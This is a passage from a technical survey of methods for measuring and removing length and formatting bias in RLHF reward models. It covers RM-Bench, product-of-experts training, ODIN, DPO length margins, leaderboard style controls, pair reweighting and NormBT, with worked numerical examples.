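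*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on QRM-Llama3-8B, an openly available reward model, using two of its training data sets. With randomly drawn prompts, the reward gaps still centred on their original values. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because different training examples usually contain different responses, so a model can widen the gap in every pair without using the prompt.

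Mao and colleagues call the part of the score that depends only on the response the "prompt-free reward". It can differ between the two responses, so unlike the prompt-only term, it does not cancel in the reward gap and can make up most of it.

They define the prompt-free part of a reward gap as the number d for which

average over prompts of σ(reward gap under that prompt − d) = 1/2

Once d is subtracted, the model on average favours neither response. The left side falls as d rises, so a binary search finds d. Suppose a pair has a reward gap of 4 under its own prompt and 0 under three others, all weighted equally. Then d is about 0.64, whereas the plain average of the gaps is 1, because one extreme prompt counts for less under this definition. Ideally, each prompt's weight reflects how likely it was to produce these two responses. When those probabilities are unknown, Mao and colleagues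 give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others.

To check that the measure detects a known bias, they built a data set in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs, and trained a small reward model on it. The prompt-free gap rose quickly for pairs with a longer chosen response and fell for the rest, as expected if the model was learning to reward length. In a second data set, they added copies of some pairs with the preference reversed, and justified the new label by adding an instruction to the prompt to be as long or as short as possible. A model has to use the prompt to fit both versions of a pair, but with ordinary training, the prompt-free part still dominated the reward gaps.

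A large prompt-free gap can be legitimate, because a response full of spelling mistakes or false statements is worse under almost any prompt. A model with a small gap can still have length bias, because it may reward length only when the prompt asks for an explanation, and that preference would vanish under an unrelated prompt. Ordinary preference data contain no mismatched prompts and responses, so training does little to determine the scores in this test. RRM, the method of Liu, Xiong and colleagues, adds such mismatches to the training data. The definition also assumes that the prompt-free part and the rest of the reward add together, which Mao and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for every reward model.

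### RM-Bench

The tests so far use the developer's existing pairs, in which style and quality vary together. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies style and quality separately, using about 1,300 prompts across chat, code, mathematics and safety. In chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with factual errors inserted, and human annotators checked both. In code and mathematics, each pair is a right and a wrong answer sampled from GPT-4o. In safety, the right response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that only sounds alarming.

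Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. GPT-4o produced the plain version by removing the formatting and the concise one by summarising. Combining three styles of the chosen response with three of the rejected one gives nine pairings, which form three splits:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
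|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

If the bias is towards longer, more formatted text, Easy pairs are bias-aligned and Hard pairs are bias-conflicting. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on each split. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a copy with one crucial word wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

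In 2024 the model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Scores have risen a great deal since. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs, which people and language models had filtered and relabelled together. The last model in the table below was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) still describes the series as state of the art in robustness to length and formatting.

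| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy − Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Earlier models* | | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 16.6 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | | | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 24.2 |
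| Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

All these figures come from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who removed training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts. They claim that the V2 models beat every earlier model on all three splits, but in their results the three smallest V2 models score below InternLM2-20B on Hard. That model's Hard score is also uncertain, since Liu, Yao and colleagues reported 50.7% for it. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little, so a developer comparing models should run them all with the same code.

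### Reading the Easy–Hard gap

Suppose a pair's reward gap is q when the styles match, and a richer style adds a fixed amount s to a response's score. The gap is then q + s in an Easy pairing and q − s in a Hard one, so the model ranks the Easy pairing correctly if q is above −s and the Hard one correctly if q is above s. The difference between the two accuracies is the share of pairs in which q lies between −s and s, meaning that style affects the reward gap more than substance does.

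A large difference can therefore mean that the model gives style a lot of weight, or that it detects few of the errors, so that even a small preference for style decides the result. The Normal score helps distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues reweighted the training pairs of a Gemma 2 reward model to improve Hard at the expense of Easy. Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, while Normal hardly changed (70.6% to 69.1%), as would happen with a smaller s. Between the 0.6B and 8B Qwen3 models in the table, Easy stayed about the same while Normal rose by 8 points and Hard by 15, so the larger model is probably also better at recognising substance.

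Neither the difference nor the Hard score is enough on its own to rank models. InternLM2-20B has a smaller difference than the 8B Qwen3 model but is less accurate on every split. In the 2024 results, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the best Hard score of the top twenty models, at 69.4%, but scored only 57.5% on Easy. It seems to have the opposite bias, towards plain, short text.

Scoring the same response in each of its styles measures the bias more directly and gives an estimate of s for every response. Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the model's reward gaps makes it comparable between models. Comparing plain text with Markdown isolates the effect of style better than a comparison involving a concise summary, because the summary also leaves out information.

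In the benchmark's chat pairs, the detailed rejected responses are longer than the chosen ones (406 tokens against 351 in plain text), so the Normal split does not fully match length there. The overall averages also don't show how much scores differ between subjects. The 2024 Skywork model averaged 95.7% on safety but scored 28.4% on Hard mathematics and 30.7% on Hard code.

There is some evidence, though from a very small sample, that a reward model's Hard score predicts how a policy trained against it will perform. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different data and the policies trained against them with PPO. Policies whose reward models had higher Hard scores in chat lost less performance when the evaluation controlled for length and Markdown.

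None of these measurements can show whether a feature is a bias or a sign of quality. RM-Bench avoids the question by making one response in each pair wrong, so that response should lose regardless of style. It does not test how much a reward model should favor detail or formatting when both answers are correct. A model with a positive s may be reflecting an accidental pattern in its training data, or it may have learned that readers find a long set of instructions easier to follow as a numbered list. To find out whether annotators reward length for its own sake, the developer has to check whether they still prefer the longer response when the extra length adds no information.

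## Add a bias model during training: product of experts for pairs

A developer who has fitted a bias-only model to measure a bias can also use it to train the main model. In the classifier version, Clark and colleagues fit the bias-only model and freeze it. They then multiply its probabilities by the main model's, rescale the products to sum to one, and compute the loss on the result. Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody" and the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8. Even if the main model has learned nothing and gives each class one third, the rescaled product for contradiction is 0.8. If contradiction is the correct label, the loss is already small, and the main model can reduce it only a little by learning about "nobody".

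He, Zha and Wang proposed a similar two-stage method at about the same time in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019). Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson trained the two models together instead of one after the other in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2020).

Multiplying the probabilities is justified only if, among examples with the same label, the bias features carry no information about the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption by adding two tokens to each NLI hypothesis. The first usually indicated the label, and the second showed whether the first was reliable. The bias-only model used only the first token. When that token was unreliable, the main model learned to subtract what the bias-only model would add. In those cases, it assigned an average probability of 22.5%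 to the class the first token indicated, while an unbiased model would have assigned 33%.

To fix this, Clark and colleagues have the main model learn a mixing weight g(x) for each example, which multiplies the logarithms of the bias-only probabilities. On a test set with random tokens, accuracy was 63.2% without debiasing, 71.9% with the plain product and 75.8% with the mixing weight. But the main model can set g(x) close to zero and learn the bias itself. This happened on a question-answering task, where g(x) averaged 0.13 and the method brought no improvement. Adding a penalty that pushed the weighted bias-only probabilities away from uniform raised the average g(x) to 5.16 and the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 42.3 to 51.8. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of this penalty on the test set, so the gain is probably overstated.

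### Multiplying two preference probabilities

A preference pair has only two outcomes, which makes the product simpler. Let m be the main model's reward gap and b the bias gap, meaning the bias model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The two models give the observed outcome the probabilities σ(m) and σ(b), and the opposite outcome σ(−m) and σ(−b). After multiplying and rescaling,

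P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(m)σ(b) / (σ(m)σ(b) + σ(−m)σ(−b))

Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = eᶻ, dividing the top and bottom by σ(−m)σ(−b) gives

P(chosen beats rejected) = eᵐ⁺ᵇ / (eᵐ⁺ᵇ + 1) = σ(m + b)

Multiplying the two probabilities therefore adds their reward gaps, and the loss is −log σ(m + b). A developer can implement it by adding b to the reward gap in an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The main model's weights still change by the learning rate times the residual times the feature gap, but the residual is now 1 − σ(m + b).

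For a pair with a main gap of 0.5, a bias gap of 1.5 in either direction has this effect:

| Bias gap | Total gap | Probability of the label | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| +1.5 (bias-aligned) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| −1.5 (bias-conflicting) | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

With feature gaps of equal size, the bias-conflicting pair moves the main model's weights about six times as far as the bias-aligned one.

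This can keep the main model from learning the bias. For example, suppose the longer response won 82 of 100 pairs that all have the same length difference. A well-fitted bias model gives a bias gap of +1.5 to the 82 bias-aligned pairs and −1.5 to the 18 bias-conflicting ones, since σ(1.5) is about 0.82. If the main gap is still zero, the residual is 0.18 on each bias-aligned pair and 0.82 on each bias-conflicting pair. The upward and downward pushes on the main model's length weight are then equal (82 × 0.18 and 18 × 0.82), so the weight stays at zero.

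The main model also learns less about everything else from the bias-aligned pairs. In the table, the residual falls from 0.38 to 0.12, so the main model learns less than a third as much about accuracy from a bias-aligned pair in which the chosen response is also more accurate. Clark and colleagues note the same drawback for classifiers and describe it as a reduction in training data.

### Requirements for the bias model

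The bias gap has to change sign when the two responses swap places, or the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A would not sum to one. A weighted length gap meets this requirement, but the absolute length gap and an intercept do not. An intercept could also shrink the main model's residual towards zero on every pair if the chosen response always came first.

A bias model that reads only the prompt has no effect on pairwise training, because it gives both responses the same score. The bias gap is then zero and the loss is the ordinary one. In classification, by contrast, Clark and colleagues built a bias-only model for a visual question-answering data set from the type of question alone, because the answer to "How many...?" was so often 2. A reward model's bias model can still use the prompt to set how much a bias feature counts, as in σ(m + g(x) × b). This is the pairwise form of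 the learned mixing weight. It keeps the sign rule as long as g(x) does not depend on the order of the responses.

The size of the bias gap matters as much as its direction. Training pushes the sum of the main gap m and the bias gap b towards the true log-odds of the preference, so the main model learns the log-odds minus b, including any error in b. Suppose the bias model adds 0.4 per 100 words. At a difference of 1,000 words, its gap is 4. If the main gap is 0.5 in favour of the winner, the residual is 0.01 when the longer response won and 0.97 when the shorter one did. A few pairs where the shorter response won, perhaps mislabelled, can dominate a batch. And if the annotators' preference for length levels off at 1, the main model has to learn −3 to compensate, which penalises very long responses.

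A bounded bias term avoids this, and two leaderboards that correct for length use one. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) divides the length gap by its standard deviation and applies tanh, which levels off at −1 and +1. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), about the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, divides the gap by the sum of the two lengths, so answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 and answers of 520 and 500 tokens by only 0.02.

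### A small language model as the bias expert

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied the product of experts to reward models in *Loose lips sink ships*. Their main expert is a language model with 7 billion parameters, and their bias expert is a language model with 560 million. They expected the bias expert, which was small and had a higher learning rate, to pick up simple patterns such as length without being given length as a feature. They also added random noise to its token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) to disrupt the meaning of the text. They trained both experts together on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues and a related data set, rm-static, and used only the main expert for PPO.

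The table gives their results on HH for three starting models, the last of which is Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model. The correlations are Spearman rank correlations between length and reward.

| | BLOOMZ | LLaMA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length correlation, ordinary reward model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Length correlation, main expert | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Output length before PPO | 502 | 468 | 513 |
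| After PPO on ordinary reward model | 513 | 503 | 689 |
| After PPO on main expert | 507 | 485 | 586 |

Shen and colleagues give no unit for the output lengths, but they capped outputs at 512 tokens, so an average of 689 is probably in characters. With the main expert, outputs grew roughly half as much during PPO as with the ordinary reward model. On rm-static, growth was 55% to 70% smaller. The correlations fell less consistently, and hardly at all for LLaMA.

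Counting ties as half a win, the Alpaca policy trained on the main expert beat the one trained on the ordinary reward model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by human annotators and 59.6% of those judged by GPT-4. The human sample was small. Shen and colleagues also claim higher rewards along with shorter outputs, but their figures only partly support this. For LLaMA, all five reward models in their comparison gave the policy trained on the main expert a lower average score than the ordinary PPO policy on both data sets.

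The main expert also ranked slightly more held-out pairs correctly, 67.1% or 67.5% depending on the variant, compared with 66.9% for an ordinary BLOOMZ reward model. Removing a pattern that predicts the labels normally lowers accuracy on data from the same source, as it usually did for Clark and colleagues. The small gain may mean that length barely predicts the labels in HH, or that the main expert kept most of what it had learned about length.

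### Problems with the formula and the bias expert

Shen and colleagues print the combined reward as

Softmax(log r_main(x, y) + log r_bias(x, y))

and put the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' combined rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss. This is Clark and colleagues' formula with reward scores in place of class probabilities. A reward score can be negative, as many of the average scores in the paper are, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Softmax also has to normalise over several numbers, and the formula does not specify which. If it normalises over the two responses, the combined rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their difference is then at most 1, the preference probability at most σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss at least 0.31 however clear the preference.

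The experiments' code may compute something more sensible, such as the sum of the two scores. The results are therefore evidence that training with a second, weaker expert can shorten a policy's outputs, but they do not directly test the loss −log σ(m + b). Anyone using the method should implement the sum of gaps.

The bias expert's accuracy also gives good reason to doubt that it learned mainly length. The expert ranked about 66.6% of held-out pairs correctly, within a percentage point of the main expert. The two were again within a point of each other at all four model sizes in a further comparison, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Length alone could hardly predict HH labels that well. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen HH responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, with standard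 deviations of about 74.

The output lengths also suggest that the bias expert wasn't mostly a length detector. When Shen and colleagues trained the Alpaca policy against the bias expert alone, its HH outputs averaged 684 in length, almost the same as the 689 from training with an ordinary reward model. A policy trained against a length detector should have produced much longer outputs. A small model can probably recognise a refusal or an insult even in noisy input, and in data about harmlessness those are legitimate reasons to prefer one response over another. If the bias expert learns to recognise them, training puts less pressure on the main expert to do so.

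A developer can check for this by regressing the bias expert's gap on length and other named features. If those features explain only a small part of the gap, the rest may be quality that the method would discard.

### Why joint training leaves the split open

These doubts come from a general problem with training both experts together. The loss depends only on m + b, so adding any function h(x, y) to the main model's score and subtracting it from the bias expert's leaves the loss unchanged. The function h could be a length bonus of half a point per 100 words, or the entire reward for accuracy. More preference pairs cannot determine which expert should contain h. An ordinary reward model has one free constant per prompt, whereas two jointly trained experts have a free function of the prompt and the response.

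In practice, the training procedure determines how weight is divided between the two experts, which receive the same residual on every pair. If both are weighted sums of the same features and start with all their weights at zero, plain gradient descent divides each feature's total weight between them in proportion to their learning rates. Shen and colleagues describe the bias expert's rate as typically three times the main expert's, but they list rates of 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the bias expert and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the main expert. With those rates, the main expert would get 5/13, or 38%, of the total length weight.

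It also ends up with 38% of the weight on accuracy, politeness and everything else. Its scores are an ordinary reward model's scores scaled down, so they rank every set of responses in the same order. In this simple case, a higher learning rate for the bias expert therefore doesn't reduce bias by itself. Debiasing requires a difference in what the two experts can represent, or in what the training objective allows them to represent. Noise and a smaller network separate simple features from complex ones, which is only loosely related to separating length from quality.

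The cleanest solution is to give the bias model only the differences between the two responses in named features, fit it first, and then freeze it, as in the original classifier method. A developer who trains the bias model and the reward model together needs another constraint.

### Two heads with a constraint

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds such a constraint into a single network. Its reward model computes two scores from the same internal state, with one linear layer (a "head") for quality and another for length. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the sum of the two scores, so the model is a product of two experts that share almost all their parameters. The sum of two linear heads is itself a linear head, so the second head adds no capacity, although Chen and colleagues suggest that it does. With the Bradley-Terry loss alone, the split between the two heads would be arbitrary.

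They therefore add a term for length,

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation over the responses in a training batch. It penalises any correlation between the quality score and length, and rewards a positive one between the length score and length. Another term penalises overlap between the two heads' weight vectors. Setting every weight in the quality head to zero would minimise its correlation and the overlap, so Chen and colleagues also normalise the weights to rule this out. After training they discard the length head.

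They tested ODIN on human-labelled conversations from the OpenAssistant project, where the chosen response was longer in 66% of the test pairs.

| | Ordinary reward model | Length term only | Length and overlap terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Chosen response longer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Rejected response longer | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

With both terms, Kendall's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the quality head still misranked more than half of the bias-conflicting pairs. This may be because longer answers in the data really are better more often than not. It may also be because the batch correlation pools responses to different prompts, so it can be zero while the correlation within pairs is positive.

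The policies improved more clearly. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and used GPT-4 to compare them at equal output length. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained on the quality head beat the best ones trained on an ordinary reward model, including those trained with a length penalty during reinforcement learning. Eight students who rated a sample of the outputs also preferred the ODIN policies, although their instructions listed brevity as a criterion.

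How much accuracy falls depends on how much information the pairs contain besides length. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on WebGPT, the data set on which length balancing had already brought accuracy close to chance. ODIN lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 57.9%. Bu and colleagues argue that it suppresses length even when people want longer answers, such as when they ask for a simple explanation.

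Their alternative keeps the length head and adds a third head that reads the prompt and sets a weight for the length score. The final reward is

quality score + g(x) × length score

which is close to Clark and colleagues' learned mixing weight, except that the bias part stays in the reward after training. The quality and length heads also each have their own Bradley-Terry loss, so each must predict preferences without the other, which further restricts the split. Accuracy was 63.2%, slightly above the ordinary reward model. After PPO, this policy's answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary reward model and 206 for ODIN. GPT-4o preferred it to the ordinary policy in 37% of comparisons and the reverse in 28%, while ODIN won 28% and lost 31%. The method is suited to a developer who wants length to count on some prompts. It gives no guarantee that the learned weight is the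 legitimate one, because the weight comes from the same biased labels.

### A fixed length margin in DPO

Park and colleagues avoid fitting a bias model altogether. They add a length term with a fixed weight α to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(implicit reward gap + α × length gap)

DPO uses the implicit reward in place of a learned score. The formula is a pairwise product of experts with a bias model whose single weight the developer sets by hand. Park and colleagues derived it differently, by subtracting α per token from the reward in the usual reinforcement-learning objective, solving for the best policy, and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss.

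Park and colleagues used α = 0.01 on HH, so 100 extra tokens add 1 to the gap. With an implicit reward gap of 0.5, the residual is 0.18 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer and 0.62 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Standard DPO produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the preference data, on both HH and a summarisation data set. The margin kept lengths close to those of the starting model. With other settings equal, it did not significantly change GPT-4-judged win rates against the data sets' chosen responses. Among policies whose answers had similar lengths, those trained with the margin had win rates up to 20 percentage points higher on HH and 15 on summarisation.

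Checking for bias only on held-out pairs can miss length bias in the policy's own answers. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained policies' own answers, even for policies trained with the margin. The margin corrects how the model learns from the length gaps in the training pairs, and the policy's own answers can lie well outside the range of those gaps.

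A developer could take α from a bias-only regression instead of choosing it by hand, but this tends to overcorrect. Suppose the log-odds of a preference rise by 1 per unit of quality and by 0.2 per 100 words, and responses 100 words longer are better by 0.3 units on average. A regression on length alone gives a weight of about 0.5 per 100 words, because the weight includes the effect of the extra quality. The main model then has to learn a length weight of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so it gives the shorter of two equally good responses a higher score.

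Over all pairs, this main model's reward gap is roughly uncorrelated with the length gap, which may be what the developer wanted. To make length irrelevant between equally good responses, the developer needs the smaller weight of 0.2, and can estimate it only by including a measure of quality in the regression along with length.

### Length terms in leaderboards

Leaderboards for language models can include such a measure because they rank whole models. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and a Bradley-Terry regression gives each model one strength. LMSYS added gaps in length, headers, bold text and lists to this regression:

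P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + style weights × style gaps)

The LMSYS regression has the same form as m + b and also fits both parts together, but its data can usually separate the two. Each language model's strength is a single number for all its answers, so it cannot rise when one answer is long. As long as each model's answers vary in relative length, the regression can estimate the effect of length separately. A neural reward model has no such constraint, because it takes the response itself as input and can represent length as easily as the bias model can.

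With the style terms, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be long. Similarly, if a bias model for reward training includes only formatting, its formatting weights will partly reflect length.

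Later versions add more features. Arena's *Sentiment Control* includes emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also controls for loading time. Even with these controls, the style weights are not causal estimates. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and plans randomised trials to separate the two effects.

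AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with a baseline model's on 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression with a model term, their bounded length term and a term for each instruction's difficulty, then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. When the baseline model was told to be concise or verbose, its win rate against its standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before this correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

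Dubois and colleagues also found a way to cheat the correction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Bad answers were then always short, so the regression attributed their losses to length, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A small penalty on the length weight made the regression attribute poor results to the model first, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%. In reward-model training, a penalty on the bias model's weights likewise shifts credit to the main model, but this leaves more of the length bias in the reward. Clark and colleagues' extra penalty instead makes the ensemble rely more on the bias model, at the risk of also removing some of the reward for quality.

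## Reweight the preference pairs

A developer can also keep the main model's loss and use the bias model to weight each pair. Clark and colleagues describe the classifier version, which multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct label. Suppose the bias-only model gives a hypothesis containing "nobody" a 0.8 probability of contradiction and a 0.1 probability of each of the other two labels. The example then gets a weight of 0.2 if the correct label is contradiction and 0.9 if it is neutral or entailment.

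For a preference pair, the correct label is that the chosen response wins, and the bias model gives this outcome a probability of σ(bias gap). The rule becomes

weight = 1 − σ(bias gap)

A bias-aligned pair with a bias gap of +1.5 gets a weight of 0.18, and a bias-conflicting pair with a gap of −1.5 gets 0.82. In the earlier example, where the longer response won 82 of 100 pairs, the 82 bias-aligned pairs have a combined weight of about 15, and so do the 18 bias-conflicting pairs, so length no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

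With only two outcomes, this rule has the same target as the product of experts. Let L be the true log-odds that response A beats response B, and let b be the bias model's score for A minus its score for B. Pairs that A won get a weight of 1 − σ(b) and pairs that B won get σ(b), so weighting multiplies the odds by (1 − σ(b))/σ(b) = e⁻ᵇ. A flexible main model therefore learns L − b, as it would in a product of experts. Like the product of experts, the rule overcorrects if b includes the effect of the extra quality that longer responses tend to have.

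Product of experts and reweighting give different results when there are three labels. Suppose hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions 80% of the time, and neutral or entailed 10% of the time each. In a product of experts, the main classifier learns nothing from the word and gives each label a probability of one third. Reweighting changes the proportions to 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, so the main classifier still learns to give contradiction a probability of 0.47. Reweighting therefore only reduces the bias in this classifier, but with preference pairs it removes the bias entirely if the bias model is accurate.

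Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative. A common measure of this is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 82 and 18 pairs, the effective size is 59. If the longer response had won 98 of 100 pairs, it would be about 8, and the two bias-conflicting pairs would have as much total weight as the other 98. If both were mislabeled, half of the total weight would be on wrong labels.

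Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MWPO*, use a length weight of this kind in DPO:

σ(λ × (rejected length − chosen length))

This equals 1 − σ(λ × length gap), so it is the pairwise rule with a bias model whose single weight, λ, the developer sets by hand. Park and colleagues' fixed margin has the same target, but Xu and colleagues argue that an added term is hard to tune because the scale of the rewards varies between data sets and models. Their policy, trained with the length weight alone, wrote answers more than 20% shorter than standard DPO's. At moderate strengths it also had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, but at high strengths its answers could be so short that they omitted key information.

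The full method also weights each pair by σ(implicit reward gap), which favours pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Used alone, this weight produced longer answers than standard DPO, because implicit reward gaps in these data rise with length gaps. A model that relies on length will be most confident about pairs in which the longer answer is labelled as preferred, so weighting by its confidence can strengthen the bias.

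### Balance the size of the gaps as well as their direction

A simpler approach is to drop or down-weight pairs until the longer response wins exactly half the time. For length this isn't enough, because the Bradley-Terry loss responds to the size of each gap as well as its direction. Suppose the chosen response is 200 tokens longer in half of the pairs and 50 tokens shorter in the other half. A Bradley-Terry model with length as its only feature settles at the weight w where the two halves push equally hard:

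200 × (1 − σ(200w)) = 50 × (1 − σ(−50w))

The solution is about 0.0086 per token, which makes both sides about 30. A response 200 tokens longer than another therefore scores 1.7 higher, even though longer responses win no more often than shorter ones.

Any classifier with a continuous feature has the same problem. Suppose half of the formal texts in a data set are 200 tokens longer than average and the other half are 50 tokens shorter, while half of the informal texts are 200 tokens shorter than average and the other half are 50 tokens longer. A text of above-average length is then equally likely to be formal or informal, but logistic regression still learns a weight of 0.0086 per token in favour of "formal". The NLI examples avoid the problem only because a word such as "nobody" is either present or absent.

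Weights from a fitted bias model account for the size of each feature gap. In the example with pairs, a length-only regression gives bias gaps of +1.72 and −0.43, so the weights, 1 − σ(bias gap), are 0.15 and 0.61. The products 200 × 0.15 and 50 × 0.61 are both about 30, so length has no overall pull on a main model that starts with a length weight of zero. This holds for every feature in the regression, because the fit makes the average of weight × feature gap equal zero.

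Singhal and colleagues balance within 10-token bins, which is stricter and also guards against nonlinear effects of length. In this example, the longer response is preferred in every pair that differs by 200 tokens and the shorter one in every pair that differs by 50, so their procedure would discard the whole data set.

### Negative weights and swapped labels

Positive weights can only change how much each existing pair counts. If the chosen response is longer in every pair, every pair with a positive weight raises the reward model's weight on length, so reweighting can slow that increase but can't reverse it. An accurate bias model would give every pair a weight close to zero, which amounts to discarding the data. Reweighting a classifier's training examples has the same limit if every hypothesis with "nobody" is a contradiction.

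A negative weight trains the model to score the rejected response above the chosen one. Because the pair's loss, −log σ(reward gap), has no upper limit, the model could keep lowering the total loss by making the reward gap ever more negative. Wang and colleagues' method produces some negative weights, and they avoid this problem by swapping the chosen and rejected responses and using the weight's absolute value.

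The swap does not have the same effect as the negative weight. The slope of the ordinary loss with respect to the reward gap is −(1 − σ(reward gap)). After the swap, the loss is −log σ(−reward gap) and its slope is σ(reward gap). Dividing the new slope by the old one gives

−σ(reward gap) / (1 − σ(reward gap)) = −e^(reward gap)

so a swap multiplies the pair's gradient by −e^(reward gap), whereas a weight of −1 would multiply it by −1.

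| Reward gap under the original label | Strength of push with a weight of −1 | Strength of push after a swap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The swap has the strongest effect while the model still agrees with the original label, and its effect fades once the model has reversed its ranking. A negative weight does the opposite. The swap is safer to train with, but if a method calculated a specific negative weight, the swap doesn't apply that weight as calculated. Wang and colleagues call the swap a heuristic and say they are still looking for a more principled treatment.

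Swapping the labels to create a bias-conflicting pair also reverses the preference for every other feature that differs between the responses. If the chosen response is both longer and more accurate, the swap adds a false label that lowers the reward model's weight on accuracy as well as length.

### NormBT: divide out the distance between responses

Xie and colleagues weight each pair according to its representation distance, which is the distance between the network's final internal states for the two responses. They do not use a bias model. In the score layer, the size of a pair's update is exactly the residual times this distance. For the rest of the network, they derive an upper bound of the same form by assuming that changes to the network's parameters have similar effects on responses with similar internal states.

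A correct program and a copy with one wrong variable may produce a small update even if the model ranks them wrongly, because its internal states for the two are nearly the same. Its internal states for a refusal and a harmful answer are much further apart, so that pair can produce a large update even if the model already ranks it correctly. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with similar reward gaps and found that, within each group, the gradient still grew with the distance between internal states. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in four categories, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

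Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

average distance / distance of this pair

where the average is a running one over recent batches. If the average is 5, a pair with a distance of 2 gets a weight of 2.5 and a pair with a distance of 10 gets 0.5. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss just by moving the responses apart. The running average is important because the scale of the internal states drifts during training. Without it, accuracy on RewardBench fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% of the ordinary loss.

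Xie and colleagues trained two small language models as reward models, each on about 80,000 pairs from two collections, Unified-Feedback and Skywork-Reward-Preference. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model and data | All, ordinary loss | All, NormBT | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
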